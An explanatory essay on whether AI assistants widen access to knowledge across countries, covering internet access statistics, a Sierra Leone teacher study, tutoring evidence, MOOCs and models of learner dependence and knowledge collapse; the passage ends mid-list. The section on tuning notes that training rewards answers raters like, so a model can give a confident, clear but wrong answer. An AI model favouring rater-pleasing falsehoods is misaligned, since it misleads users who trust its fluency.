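# AI assistants as a universal source of knowledge: access, dependence and who benefits across countries

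## What an AI assistant changes about getting knowledge, and who can reach one

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a conversational program that runs on a large language model and answers questions in ordinary language. Since OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, people in most countries have begun to ask assistants questions they would once have taken to a teacher, a library or a search engine. The assistant is therefore a new knowledge interface, meaning a way to get at recorded knowledge, like a library catalogue.

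Some expect AI assistants to give patient, expert explanations to people who never had a tutor or a decent library. Others expect learners to lose abilities they no longer practise, answers and writing to become more alike, and most of the gains to go to people and countries already ahead. Much of the disagreement is about how people get from a question to its answer.

### How an assistant produces an answer

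A large language model predicts text by computing, from the words so far, a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Engineers train it on an enormous body of writing, much of it from the web, by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, so that the tokens that actually came next become more probable. Predicting the next line of a biology textbook requires some knowledge of biology, so the weights come to store a good deal of that knowledge.

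At this stage the model only continues text. If a user types "Why does a vaccine need a second dose?", it may well continue with more exam questions instead of an answer, so companies tune it to respond helpfully. People write sample answers, or compare two of the model's answers and mark the better one, and further training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. Tuning produces the orderly, helpful manner that users recognise. It also rewards answers that raters like, which are not always true. A rater who knows little about measles can easily prefer a clear, confident paragraph that is wrong.

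The model generates its answer one token at a time, computing each one from the question and the tokens already generated. Many current models generate some working before the answer. The model's weights are numbers that make some continuations likelier than others, and they contain no entry for "vaccine, second dose" to look up. This is why an assistant can adapt the same explanation for a child or a nurse, and also why it can state a falsehood in the same tone as a fact.

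Web search helps reduce errors and can supply information newer than the model's training text. The program runs a search and gives the model passages from the results, and the model writes an answer from them, usually with links. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI extended this feature to all logged-in free users of ChatGPT in December 2024. Users still receive a summary, though, and have to open the links to check whether it represents the sources fairly.

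### One question, three ways to ask it

A traditional search engine returns a ranked list of pages that other people wrote and leaves the user to choose among them, while an assistant returns one finished text. Google has blurred this distinction by putting AI-written summaries on its results pages, and has added a "Web" tab for people who prefer plain links, as Gizmodo noted. Queries in Google's conversational AI Mode are about three times longer than traditional searches, according to chief executive Sundar Pichai, whose remarks Kanchwala reported in *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'*.

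Take a pupil of thirteen who wants to know why a vaccine needs a second dose.

If she goes to a library, she needs one that is open and close enough to reach, perhaps with a bus fare, and it must have a suitable book in a language she reads. She doesn't need a device or data. She does have to work out that the answer is in a chapter on immunity, then get through a page or two written for someone older. An author, an editor and probably a librarian have vetted what she reads, but the book may be twenty years old, and she can't get another explanation from it if she doesn't understand a sentence.

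To use a search engine, she needs a phone or computer, electricity, a signal, money for data, and enough spelling to type the right keywords. In a second or so she has a health ministry's page, a news story, and possibly something by a campaigner against vaccination. She now has to choose among them herself, which is hard at thirteen, but she can use the names and dates on the pages and can see that the pages disagree.

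An assistant requires the same phone, electricity and signal, though plain text uses little data. She can ask in a clumsy sentence, or aloud if she reads poorly, and then ask what an antibody is. It will probably reply that the first dose primes the immune system and the second strengthens the response and makes it last. That is right for many vaccines, but one dose of measles vaccine protects most children, and doctors give the second mainly to protect the few who did not respond to the first. An assistant may well explain this correctly if she mentions measles. But she may not know that the answer depends on the vaccine, and if she doesn't name it, she gets a fluent explanation that mostly doesn't apply to measles, with nothing on the screen to indicate this.

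So the assistant does much of the searching and some of the reading for her. She still needs a phone and a signal, and the assistant can make the answer harder to judge, because she no longer sees sources side by side unless she looks for them.

### What "universal" would require

"Universal" has a conventional meaning in connectivity statistics. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, treats internet use as universal once at least 95 per cent of a population is online. The threshold is below 100 per cent to allow for people who may never want to connect, according to a note in ITU's *Almost three-quarters of the population are online* (2025). ITU also has a more demanding goal, "universal and meaningful connectivity", under which everyone can use the internet in good conditions, at an affordable cost, wherever and whenever they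 need it.

The World Bank publication *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence* (Mahler, Wang and Weber, 2026) lists four things a country needs to benefit fully from AI: reliable and affordable internet, local data that make the tools accurate, a population with digital skills, and computing power. Countries can use computing power located abroad, so a pupil does not need a data centre in her own country. To serve her, a universal source of knowledge would have to be within reach, affordable, accurate and in a language she understands, and she would need the skill to use its answers.

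**Reach.** An estimated 6.3 billion people, 76 per cent of the world's population, use the internet in 2026, and 2 billion remain offline, according to ITU (2026). The agency's figures for the richest and poorest groups of countries are far apart:

| | High-income countries | Low-income countries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People who use the internet | 93% | 32% |
| People aged 10 and over who own a mobile phone | over 95% | 57% |
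| People within range of a 5G network | 86% | 4% |
| Monthly mobile data per broadband subscription | 20 GB | 3.4 GB |

Lack of mobile coverage explains only a small part of why people are offline. Worldwide, 97 per cent of people live within range of at least a 3G network, so most of those offline could in principle connect. Internet use also differs within countries, with 82 per cent of urban residents online against 63 per cent of rural residents, and 79 per cent of men against 74 per cent of women.

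These figures are estimates, and those for poor countries are uncertain. ITU's 2025 edition put internet use in low-income countries at 23 per cent, but the jump to 32 per cent does not represent one year's growth, because ITU revises its past figures with every edition. The same two editions show urban internet use falling from 85 to 82 per cent, which is very unlikely to have happened. Few countries run regular household surveys, and ITU fills the gaps with statistical models, as the methodology in its *Measuring digital development* (2025) explains.

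**Affordability.** Most users pay nothing for the assistant itself. ChatGPT has over 1.2 billion weekly users and over 100 million paying ones, or roughly one in twelve, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg story. Advertising on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan covers some of the cost of serving users who don't pay.

Using an assistant also requires an internet connection, which is less affordable in the poorest countries. A United Nations commission on broadband set a target that basic access should cost no more than 2 per cent of gross national income per head. ITU reports that the median price of a mobile data package is now 1.2 per cent worldwide, but 6.1 per cent in the least developed countries. These figures understate the burden on an ordinary household, because national income includes a good deal of money that households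 never spend. Mahler and colleagues compare the price with household spending instead, and find that in low-income countries a 5 GB package costs more than 15 per cent of the average person's budget. Food takes around 60 per cent, and they estimate that the package would use up nearly half of what is left.

**Language.** English accounts for nearly half of the world's web addresses and a disproportionate share of the good text on which companies train their models, according to Mahler and colleagues. Many languages of poorer countries are low-resource languages, meaning that little digital text exists for training a model. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* (2025) found lower use of AI in countries where such languages dominate, including Malawi and Laos, even after adjusting for income and internet access. Language is the likely explanation, though a comparison between countries cannot rule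 out other differences.

**Accuracy.** No agency publishes worldwide figures on how accurate AI assistants are. An assistant may explain immunity correctly in English but badly in Chichewa, or give the vaccination schedule for the wrong country. Researchers can find such errors only by testing the assistant in each language and on each topic.

Only 88 countries have sent ITU any data on digital skills since 2020, and only eight have sent enough to calculate an overall level. In the lowest-scoring of those eight, only 16 per cent of people online have basic skills or better, against 74 per cent in the highest. ITU infers skill from what people say they have done in the past three months, and one activity in an area is enough to count as basic. "Information and data literacy" includes checking whether information is reliable, but also looking up goods or services, so someone who has only compared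 shoe prices counts as having basic skills in this area. The measure therefore doesn't show whether people can question a well-written paragraph about measles.

Microsoft estimates that nearly four billion people, about half the world, lack the basics for using AI, which it says include electricity, an internet connection and digital skills. This is about twice the number ITU counts as offline, largely because it includes people who are connected but have few digital skills. The total is only rough because few countries measure those skills.

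### How many people use an assistant

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users. In October, Google's Sundar Pichai said that the Gemini app had reached 1 billion users, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), which doesn't give the period the count covers. Adding the two figures would double-count the many people who use both.

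Neither number is clearly a count of distinct people. According to a 2025 study by OpenAI researchers, the company counted logged-in users by their accounts and everyone else by cookies, the small files a website leaves in a browser. This method counts a person with two accounts twice, and may do the same for someone who visits from a phone and a laptop without logging in. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026), which revisited that study, found no evidence of deliberate inflation, but also no reliable public estimate of how many distinct people use the service. It is unclear whether OpenAI still counts users this way.

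Taken at face value, 1.2 billion is a little under one in five people online and about one in seven people worldwide. The true total for all assistants could well be higher, since other companies dominate in China, but it would still be far below 95 per cent. Use is also much heavier in rich countries, even among people who are already online.

### Access, skill and outcome

Researchers who study the internet describe three levels of the digital divide. The first is access, meaning who has a device and a connection. The second is skill, meaning who among the connected can use them well. The third is outcomes, meaning who ends up better off, for instance by learning or earning more. A country can close the gap in access and still have as wide a gap in outcomes as before if people who were already well educated get more out of the same tool.

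Usage records, which companies make by counting and classifying their own users' activity, mostly describe access and habits. They include both the level of use, which is how much AI a country uses per person, and the share of use, which is the part of its AI use that goes to one purpose. The two are easy to confuse. If half of a country's conversations with an assistant concern coursework, the share for coursework is high, but the country may still have very few students who use an assistant.

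Outcomes are harder to observe. Suppose the pupil asks an assistant to do her homework on immunity. Handing a mental task to a tool is cognitive offloading, and it may be harmless, as it usually is with a calculator. It becomes learner dependence if she does well with the assistant but, without it, does worse than if she had never used it. Two further worries concern whole populations. Homogenisation is a fall in the variety of answers, writing or ideas among people who use the same or similar models. Supplier dependence is a country's reliance on a few foreign companies for a service its schools or citizens have come to need.

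To detect learner dependence, researchers need to know how pupils would have done without the AI assistant. Comparing users with non-users does not show this, because keen pupils may adopt the assistant sooner, or struggling pupils may rely on it more. A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning the assistant at random. With enough pupils, the two groups are alike on average at the start, so researchers can attribute a later difference between them to the assistant.

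Trials use different tests, so researchers usually report effects in standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely a group's scores spread around their average. If an exam has an average of 60 marks and an SD of 10, roughly two thirds of pupils typically score between 50 and 70. An effect of 0.2 SD on that exam is two marks, which would move a pupil from the middle of a group of 100 past about eight others.

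## The argument that AI assistants widen access to knowledge

The argument that assistants spread knowledge to people who have little of it runs in four steps:

1. Much of the knowledge people need is already written down.
2. What keeps people from it is cost, language, reading level and having nobody to ask.
3. An assistant lowers each of these barriers.
4. The gain is largest for people whose alternatives are worst, so gaps narrow.

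Gabriel Demombynes, who manages the World Bank's Human Capital Project, made an early version of the argument that AI assistants widen access to knowledge. In *Will artificial intelligence change the course for human development?*, a World Bank blog post from the days of ChatGPT-3.5, he wrote that AI might deliver "individualized tutoring at low cost and large scale". OpenAI, which sells AI assistants, was more confident in its August 2026 report on education, *Learning Never Stops*. It wrote that "AI is expanding access to the attention students require to gain mastery", though it also called the evidence on learning early and mixed. Daniel Björkegren, an economist at Columbia University, wrote for the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, that for the world's poorest people AI "may improve access to advice on health, business, education, and countless other needs".

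Björkegren also led the field study most directly relevant to the first three steps. He has since received research funding from OpenAI, which announced the award in *AI and the Next Development Leap* (2026), more than a year after the study came out.

### What teachers in Sierra Leone asked

*Could AI Leapfrog the Web?* (Björkegren, Choi and colleagues, 2025) analysed 40,350 queries that 469 teachers and head teachers in Sierra Leone sent to an AI assistant over 17 months. The assistant appeared as a contact in WhatsApp and passed each query to an OpenAI model. About 69 per cent of the teachers surveyed consulted books for information about teaching, but only 37 per cent consulted the internet. In 2020 only 6 per cent of the country's primary schools had electricity and 1 per cent had internet access, but 86 per cent of all schools were within range of a mobile signal.

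About 69 per cent of the queries asked for facts or concepts. To see whether the web already held the answers, the researchers entered a random sample of the queries into Google's Sierra Leonean site. For 74 per cent of the sample, at least one of the top five results contained most of the core ideas in the assistant's answer. This is decent evidence that the knowledge is already written down, but the researchers judged the results against the assistant's answers, so the comparison can't detect anything missing from both.

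Local knowledge is most likely to be missing. Only 2 per cent of the search results came from Sierra Leonean sites, while 86 per cent came from American ones. In his conversation with OpenAI, Björkegren said a useful assistant would need to know things such as which equipment a school has and what time the local market meets. Someone has to record these facts before any model can learn them. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) warns that countries must adapt the AI tools they import to local languages, institutions and data.

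The study found that loading a web page from the search results, with its images, code and advertisements, used 2,499 kilobytes of data on average, while an answer from the assistant used 0.80 kilobytes. At local data prices, a thousand web pages cost $2.41. A thousand answers would have cost $30.70 in early 2022, but by 2024 the price had fallen to $0.30, 87 per cent less than the web pages. Almost all of that $0.30 is the cost of computing, which whoever runs the service has to pay. A teacher would pay less than a tenth of a cent for the data for a thousand answers. Björkegren said in August 2026 that with newer figures the assistant was 98 per cent cheaper.

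The saving depends on someone paying for the computing. According to *Are LLMs Useful in the Poorest Schools?* (2023), an earlier paper on the same project, a $20 monthly ChatGPT subscription was equal to 52 per cent of Sierra Leone's monthly economic output per person.

The researchers also asked 25 teachers from around the world to rate answers without knowing their source. The teachers scored the assistant's answers more than a point higher than web pages on a five-point scale, for both relevance and helpfulness. They judged that 10 per cent of the assistant's answers contained inaccurate information, compared with 31 per cent of the web pages. However, they rated each page on its own, while a person searching the web can compare several. Raters from other countries were also poorly placed to notice answers that were wrong for Sierra Leone.

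The study provides very little evidence about language, because the assistant worked only in English and 95 per cent of the teachers surveyed named English as a main language at home. Tests in other languages, covered in a later section, had less encouraging results.

About 70 per cent of the teachers used the assistant in their first month, and roughly 25 per cent did in their seventeenth. The median teacher used it about once a month. That still compares well with web search, which only a quarter of surveyed teachers used for their teaching at least monthly. But these figures exclude people who never sent a query after the day of their training, so use among everyone offered the assistant was lower.

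All of these teachers had a phone that could run WhatsApp, but many people have no internet service on their phones. NextBillion's *SMS Charges May Be Inhibiting the Use of AI* (2025) estimates that about a billion people hold around 1.7 billion phones without active internet service. An assistant could reach them by text message, but Björkegren told OpenAI that each message costs a developer about five cents, so 98 per cent of the budget would go on sending texts. In sub-Saharan Africa, nearly a third of rural schools lack reliable electricity and more than two thirds lack dependable internet access, according to the World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026).

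### When information is not what people lack

Writing in Under Development in June 2026, Deena Mousa argued that the main obstacles in most poor countries are political and structural, rather than a lack of information. Programmes that advise farmers, for example, often increased farmers' knowledge and even got them to adopt new practices, but had inconsistent effects on harvests and profits. Many farmers had no credit to buy seed and fertiliser, or no market for the extra crop. Similarly, an earlier diagnosis of breast cancer does little for a woman who can't get chemotherapy.

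Both sides of this dispute cite an experiment in which management consultants gave free advice to textile firms in India and productivity rose by 17 per cent. Marginal Revolution's *How might AI impact developing economies?* (2023), a post on an economics blog, cites it as proof that expertise can transform a business, and so as a reason to want everyone to have access to an expert. Mousa points out that the gain came slowly, even with consultants on site, and that few firms adopted the same practices on their own. She thinks people learn good management by doing it.

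Mousa's objection is strong where knowledge is only a means to income or health, but weaker against the narrower claim about learning. A pupil who wants to know why a vaccine needs a second dose does lack an explanation, and so does a teacher who is unsure of tomorrow's lesson. For them, the harder question is how much it helps to have someone or something to ask.

### Bloom's "two sigma" and what tutoring achieves

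In his 1984 essay "The 2 Sigma Problem", the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom wrote that one-to-one tutoring could raise achievement by two standard deviations (sigmas), enough to move an average pupil past about 98 in every 100. On the exam used as an example earlier, that pupil would go from 60 marks to 80. The "problem" was that no school system could afford a tutor for every child, so Bloom wanted cheaper methods that were nearly as effective.

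Technologists have offered solutions to Bloom's problem ever since. Sal Khan, founder of the teaching website Khan Academy, called his 2023 talk on AI tutoring "The Two Sigma Solution", and OpenAI cites Bloom's essay in its August report.

In Education Next's *Two-Sigma Tutoring*, Paul von Hippel (2024) traced nearly all of the evidence to two of Bloom's doctoral students, Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke. They randomly assigned pupils aged roughly 9 to 14 to ordinary class teaching, tutoring, or "mastery learning", meaning class teaching followed by quizzes and corrections. The younger pupils learned probability and the older ones map-making. After three weeks, the tutored pupils did score about two standard deviations higher than those in ordinary classes.

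But tutored pupils who scored below 80 per cent on a quiz (90 in Burke's experiment) also got help with their mistakes and then a new quiz, which pupils in ordinary classes never had. Burke put this at about an extra hour of instruction a week. The mastery-learning group had the quizzes and corrections without the tutoring, and scored about 1.1 SD above the ordinary classes. That leaves around 0.9 SD for the tutoring itself, including any effect of the tutors' special training.

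Even 0.9 is high, probably in large part because of the test used. Anania and Burke chose topics that were new to the pupils and tested only those topics. Tutoring can raise scores on such a test much more easily than on an exam that draws on years of schooling. A 1982 review that von Hippel cites found an average tutoring effect of 0.84 SD on narrow tests that researchers wrote themselves, but only 0.27 SD on standardised tests.

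Later reviews pool far more evidence. *The Promise of Tutoring for PreK–12 Learning* (Nickow, Oreopoulos and Quan, 2024) combined 89 randomised trials and found an average effect of 0.288 SD. OpenAI cites this review too, as showing "consistent gains", but doesn't give the figure. *What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale?* (Kraft, Schueler and Falken, 2024) combined 265 trials and found a higher average, 0.42 SD, but the effect was much smaller in larger American programmes that used standardised tests.

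| Evidence on human tutoring | Average effect | Marks gained if the SD is 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bloom's two students, narrow tests | 2.0 SD | 20 |
| Kraft and colleagues, all 265 trials | 0.42 SD | 4.2 |
| Nickow and colleagues, 89 trials | 0.29 SD | 2.9 |
| Kraft and colleagues, programmes for 400–999 pupils | 0.21 SD | 2.1 |
| Kraft and colleagues, programmes for 1,000 pupils or more | 0.16 SD | 1.6 |

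Kraft and colleagues found that bigger tutoring programmes tended to give each tutor more pupils and each pupil fewer hours, and were often less well run. They also suspect that a growing programme takes in pupils who benefit less. In a Nashville scheme with nearly 7,000 pupils, reading scores improved modestly and mathematics scores didn't improve, according to CommonWealth Beacon's *Tutoring effectiveness decreases as programs grow in size*.

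These effects are still respectable by the standards of education research. Matthew Steinberg, who directs research at Accelerate, an organisation that promotes tutoring, replied to von Hippel in Education Next's *To Address Pandemic Learning Loss, Evidence Points to Tutoring*, comparing the 0.29 SD average with 0.13 to 0.20 SD for smaller classes and less than 0.1 SD for summer school. The advantage looks smaller at the scale of a national policy, since 0.16 SD is within his range for smaller classes.

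Two standard deviations is therefore the wrong target for an AI tutor. Von Hippel thinks a third of a standard deviation would be a triumph if a programme could achieve it cheaply, for large numbers of pupils and on a broad test. Software is well suited to some of what worked in Chicago, such as setting a quiz, explaining the mistakes and setting another. It also gives every pupil one-to-one attention, however many there are, which removes one cause of the smaller effects in large programmes.

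Tutoring's effects also have other causes. Nickow and colleagues found the largest effects in programmes that met at least three days a week and during school hours. In a scheduled session, a tutor makes the pupil do some mathematics, whereas a pupil can leave an AI assistant unopened or ask it for the answers. OpenAI acknowledges that its analysis of coursework conversations doesn't yet establish how often students use them for productive practice and how often they use them to get quick answers.

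The best argument for trying AI tutors anyway is their price. Saga Education, an intensive human tutoring scheme in the United States, cost $3,500 to $4,300 per pupil a year and raised mathematics scores by 0.16 to 0.37 standard deviations. When von Hippel wrote, Khan Academy's AI tutor cost $99 a year, so it could be good value with a small fraction of Saga's effect. But reviews of human tutoring can't establish that AI tutors have any effect. Kraft and colleagues excluded teaching by software and all trials outside the mostly rich countries of the OECD. Randomised trials of AI tutors, described in a later section, have found both gains and losses.

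### Why a large gain for the poor may not narrow a gap

Even if assistants help most where the alternatives are worst, gaps may not narrow, because that also depends on how many people in each place use them. In a hypothetical example, 60 per cent of pupils in a richer school district use an assistant and gain 2 marks each, which raises the district's average by 1.2 marks. In a poorer district, users gain 6 marks each, but only 10 per cent of pupils use an assistant, so the average rises by 0.6. The gap between the districts widens even though each user in the poorer one gains more.

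Demombynes left open how the benefits of AI would be shared. He wrote that it could be a "leveler" that helps the least skilled most, an "escalator" that lifts everyone about equally, or a "kingmaker" that benefits a few stars. The studies he had seen, on tasks such as professional writing and customer support, pointed to the first possibility, but he cautioned that the pattern might not hold in developing countries. In Sierra Leone, the few teachers with a bachelor's degree used the assistant 130 per cent more than the others, although the group was too small for the difference to be statistically significant.

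Less than 1 per cent of ChatGPT use comes from low-income countries, according to the World Bank's *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026). Björkegren, writing for the Center for Global Development, suspects that even this small share comes largely from wealthy people, who often speak English or French and do office work. To check this, he wants AI companies to publish how use varies with handset price, language and distance from a city.

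### Free university courses, an earlier trial of the argument

In 2012 several American universities and start-ups began to offer massive open online courses (MOOCs), which combined recorded lectures with computer-marked exercises and were free to anyone with an internet connection. Their advocates also said that the knowledge existed and that cost and distance kept people from it. Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) put their courses on a shared platform, edX, and let researchers study who enrolled.

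Hansen and Reich (2015), in *Democratizing Education?*, matched the addresses of 164,198 US participants in 68 of these courses to census data for their neighbourhoods. Participants lived in neighbourhoods with a median household income of $69,641, about $12,000 above the national average. Among those aged 13 to 17, the difference was more than $23,000. Schooling mattered more than income, and each extra year in a neighbourhood's average education went with 69 per cent higher odds that a resident took part.

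Among adults who started a course, neighbourhood made only a modest difference to whether they earned a certificate. Family background mattered much more among teenagers. A teenager with a college-educated parent had about 1.75 times the odds of earning a certificate of a similar teenager in the same course whose parents had no degree. These are correlations, so they can't establish whether the courses widened any gap in learning. But a large gap in who took part remained even though the courses were free.

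*The MOOC Pivot* (Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente, 2019) covers more people and a longer period, with 12.67 million registrations worldwide for Harvard and MIT courses up to May 2018. It groups learners' countries by the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines health, education and living standards. The certificate rates below are calculated from its counts.

| Human development of learner's country | Share of enrolments, 2017–18 | Share of certificates, 2017–18 | Certificates per 100 enrolments, 2012–13 | Certificates per 100 enrolments, 2017–18 |
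| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very high | 56% | 69% | 5.2 | 1.5 |
| High | 18% | 16% | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Medium | 23% | 14% | 4.5 | 0.7 |
| Low | 3% | 1% | 6.3 | 0.5 |

In the first year, learners from the least developed countries earned certificates at a slightly higher rate than anyone else. There were few of them, and they were probably unusually determined, but they could evidently do the work. Five years later, the rate for learners from the least developed countries was about a third of the rate for those from the most developed.

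Charging for certificates probably explains part of the reversal. In 2013–14, the number of certificates roughly matched the number of people who passed. By 2017–18, it roughly matched the smaller number who passed and paid, so the later rates partly reflect who could afford a certificate.

Few people finished. Just over half of those who registered never opened the course. Of those who did, 5 per cent completed it in 2013–14 and 3 per cent in 2017–18. Even among learners who said at the start that they meant to finish, only about 15 per cent did so in the final year studied. Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente also write that nearly all the growth came from the most affluent countries, but in their own table that group accounted for about 62 per cent of the growth in enrolments up to the peak in 2015–16.

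Supporters of AI assistants reply that, unlike a recorded lecture, an assistant can answer questions. Marginal Revolution's post concedes that "raw information is not enough to lead to action". Much of that information is in English, full of jargon, and written for readers in Los Angeles rather than Lagos. A chatbot can rephrase or translate it. It also requires much less commitment than a course, because a learner can ask one question, ask again if stuck, and leave.

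This is a fair reply to the completion figures, since many people presumably abandoned courses because they stopped understanding the material and had nobody to ask. It is a weaker reply to the enrolment figures, because better explanations can't help someone who never opens the tool. Free access may also not last. By 2018 edX and its main competitors had started to charge for material they used to give away, and were moving towards online master's degrees for professionals. Free assistants likewise depend on companies continuing to find them worth funding.

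Free educational media have narrowed an educational gap before. Hansen and Reich point to *Sesame Street*, the American children's television programme. Early research found that better-off children watched it more and learned at least as much from it, but later research found that it had narrowed the gap in readiness for school. Nearly every household had a television by then, and the programme's makers had poorer children in mind from the start. Hansen and Reich conclude that digital tools close gaps only when someone aims them at the students who need most help. The Sierra Leone project was aimed in this way. Its designers chose WhatsApp because it works on weak networks, trained the teachers, and had the assistant answer in short, simple sentences for classrooms with few resources. The project's results are therefore better evidence for similar projects than for an app that people must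 find and learn to use on their own.

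## The arguments that they bring dependence, sameness and unequal gains

Critics of AI assistants mostly accept that an assistant can explain things to someone who had nobody to ask, but they worry about what happens when a great many people come to rely on one.

### Dependence

A pupil who asks an assistant why a vaccine needs a second dose gets the answer but misses the practice in finding answers that she would get by working it out herself. The argument that this kind of cognitive offloading makes learners dependent has three premises: people build skill through practice, they practise less when a tool supplies the result, and they will still need the skill.

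Skill takes practice, and whether people practise less depends on what they do with the time an AI assistant saves them. A pupil who skips an easy problem may go on to a harder one. Some skills are also missed more than others. Few people regret that they can't take square roots by hand, but someone who can't estimate a sum won't notice when a typing mistake on a calculator gives an absurd answer.

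Learners may also misjudge how much they know. *Doom Researching* (2026), a conceptual paper on repeated AI-assisted searching, links offloading to an "illusion of knowing". Because a clear explanation is easy to follow, a reader can come to believe she could reproduce it and see no need to practise.

The worry about dependence is at least as old as Plato's *Phaedrus*, in which Socrates warns that writing will make learners forgetful and give them only the appearance of wisdom. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, point to this and to similar alarms about printing, the telephone and the internet as a reason to doubt the latest one. But they add that earlier tools mostly stored or transmitted what people had thought, while AI can take over reasoning from one thing to another. Calculators are a partial exception because they take over reasoning too, but only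 in arithmetic, while an assistant does so in every school subject.

### When relying on others is reasonable

Depending on what other people know is not in itself a failing, because nobody has the time, or often the training, to gather the evidence for everything they believe. In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) observed that he believed smoking causes lung cancer without having the evidence for it, and that the list of such beliefs was virtually endless.

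Hardwig argues that such beliefs can still be rational. If A has evidence for a claim and B has none, B can still have good reason to believe the claim if B has good reason to think that A has evidence for it, for instance because A has spent years investigating the subject. B's reason is about A's competence and adds no support for the claim itself. So people can pass a belief along any number of times, but the chain has to end with someone who has the evidence.

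Hardwig argued that it can be irrational to think for oneself, a conclusion many philosophers disliked. A patient who reads a little and then diagnoses herself will probably do worse than one who trusts a doctor. She can raise objections, but the doctor is better placed to judge whether they are good. Experts also have to rely on others for most of their own field. Hardwig's example was a particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists had spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and five groups in different places then split up the analysis. Many of the 99 would not have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number. Hardwig concluded that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or the knowledge belongs to the group and to no single member.

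He allowed exceptions. A layperson may refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the outcome, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. If the experts disagree, she should suspend judgement where she can. If she has no way to find out who the experts are, she can't rationally defer to anyone.

Hardwig wrote long before AI assistants, and his account doesn't fit them well, because an assistant has not investigated vaccines itself. It draws on text by people who have and people who haven't, so its answer may not trace back to evidence, and without links the user can't check. She could instead rely on the assistant's record of accuracy, as people trust a thermometer without knowing how it works, but that record may not hold in her language or on her topic. And if the assistant gives one answer without mentioning that experts disagree, she loses a reason to suspend judgement. Reliance is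 much safer when the assistant cites sources she can open, reports real disagreements, and has done well in tests on her kind of question.

Hardwig's argument is about belief, while the dependence argument is about skill. A patient doesn't need to know how to diagnose illness, but a medical student does. Dellsén makes a related distinction in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, arguing that thinking for oneself is an appropriate ideal for people who serve as experts. Hardwig wrote, "I can and do choose where to establish my intellectual autonomy". A thirteen-year-old has not made that choice yet, and if she leaves the groundwork in every subject to an assistant, some of the options may no longer be open to her later. Her school can prevent this by setting some work she must do unaided, which is probably the best practical reply to the dependence argument. Controlled trials, covered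 in a later section, have measured how much pupils lose without such precautions.

### When a whole community practises less

Offloading could make sense for each person and still harm everyone together. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents an economic model of this, in which a good decision takes both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as this patient's symptoms. Knowledge of the case is useless without general knowledge. Someone who makes an effort to learn understands her own case better and also adds a little to the general knowledge that everyone shares. Her contribution is too small for her to benefit from it, so she ignores it when she decides how much effort to put into learning.

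The stock of general knowledge, *X*, is the precision of the community's shared estimate of how the world works. It changes from one generation to the next like this:

1/*X*(next) = 1/(*X* + λ*Ie*) + Σ²

Here *e* is each person's effort, *I* is the number of people who pool what they learn, and λ is how much shared knowledge a unit of effort yields. The term Σ² is how much the world changes in the meantime, which makes old knowledge less useful. If effort stops, *X* shrinks every generation.

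In the basic model, AI only gives advice about the particular case. The more accurate the advice, the less people gain from their own effort to learn, so they make less effort and are better off at the time. But general knowledge then wears out faster than people add to it. Since effort is less useful when there is little general knowledge to build on, the next generation has even less reason to learn.

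In the model, whether AI can wipe out a community's stock of knowledge depends on how sharply people cut their effort when the reward for it falls, which economists express as an elasticity. The threshold is an elasticity of 4, at which a 10 per cent fall in the reward cuts effort by about a third. Below 4, better AI lowers the stock of knowledge, but any community that starts with some knowledge keeps some. Above 4, the stock dwindles to nothing once it falls below a critical level, and with sufficiently accurate AI it does so from any starting point. Acemoglu and colleagues call this "knowledge collapse". In both cases, improving AI beyond some level of accuracy makes people worse off in the long run, but better ways to pool what people learn always make them better off.

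An elasticity above 4 would be a drastic response. Kallel and El Louadi expect the elasticity to differ between occupations, and note that Acemoglu and colleagues did not measure it. Doctors and lawyers go on training because of licensing, liability and reputation, whatever an assistant can do, and exams have a similar effect on pupils. Kallel and El Louadi also object that AI itself adds to general knowledge, citing AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. This is a sound objection to the basic model, but Acemoglu and colleagues partly address it in an extension where AI generates new knowledge. In that version, the trap remains unless AI can fully replace human effort, but it leaves the community with little knowledge instead of none.

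Everyone in each generation of the model is also identical, and generations never overlap. Robbins argues in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that adding overlapping generations and varied preferences would change the main results. That seems likely, since a few people who study for pleasure and teach their grandchildren could keep the stock from reaching zero.

A simulation by Collins and colleagues (2026), summarised in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026), is more encouraging about how people could rely on AI safely. It starts from Rogers' paradox, a puzzle in the study of cultural evolution. Copying others takes less effort than finding things out, yet a population with many copiers ends up no better off on average, because copied knowledge goes out of date when fewer people check it against the world. Collins and colleagues found the same when people could copy from an AI system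 that tracked the population's average. The paradox disappeared once people whose copied answer had failed went back and learned for themselves. They must notice the failure and still be able to learn unaided, and the simulation also covers how reliance can weaken that ability.

### Sameness

Answers could become more alike even if nobody lost any skill. A language model produces likely continuations, so it tends towards what its training text mentions often. Tuning can strengthen this tendency, because people who rate answers may prefer one simple reply to a survey of competing views. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks what causes inflation and gets the answer "monetary policy". The answer isn't false, but it leaves out several schools of economic thought, and if millions of people ask the same few models, they will all miss those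 schools.

Peterson used the phrase "knowledge collapse" before Acemoglu and colleagues did, and for something different. In his account people may go on learning as much as ever, but from an ever narrower range, until they no longer think the rest worth looking for. His simulation works as follows:

1. The truth is a bell-shaped curve with fairly thick tails. The middle stands for common ideas and the tails for rare ones.
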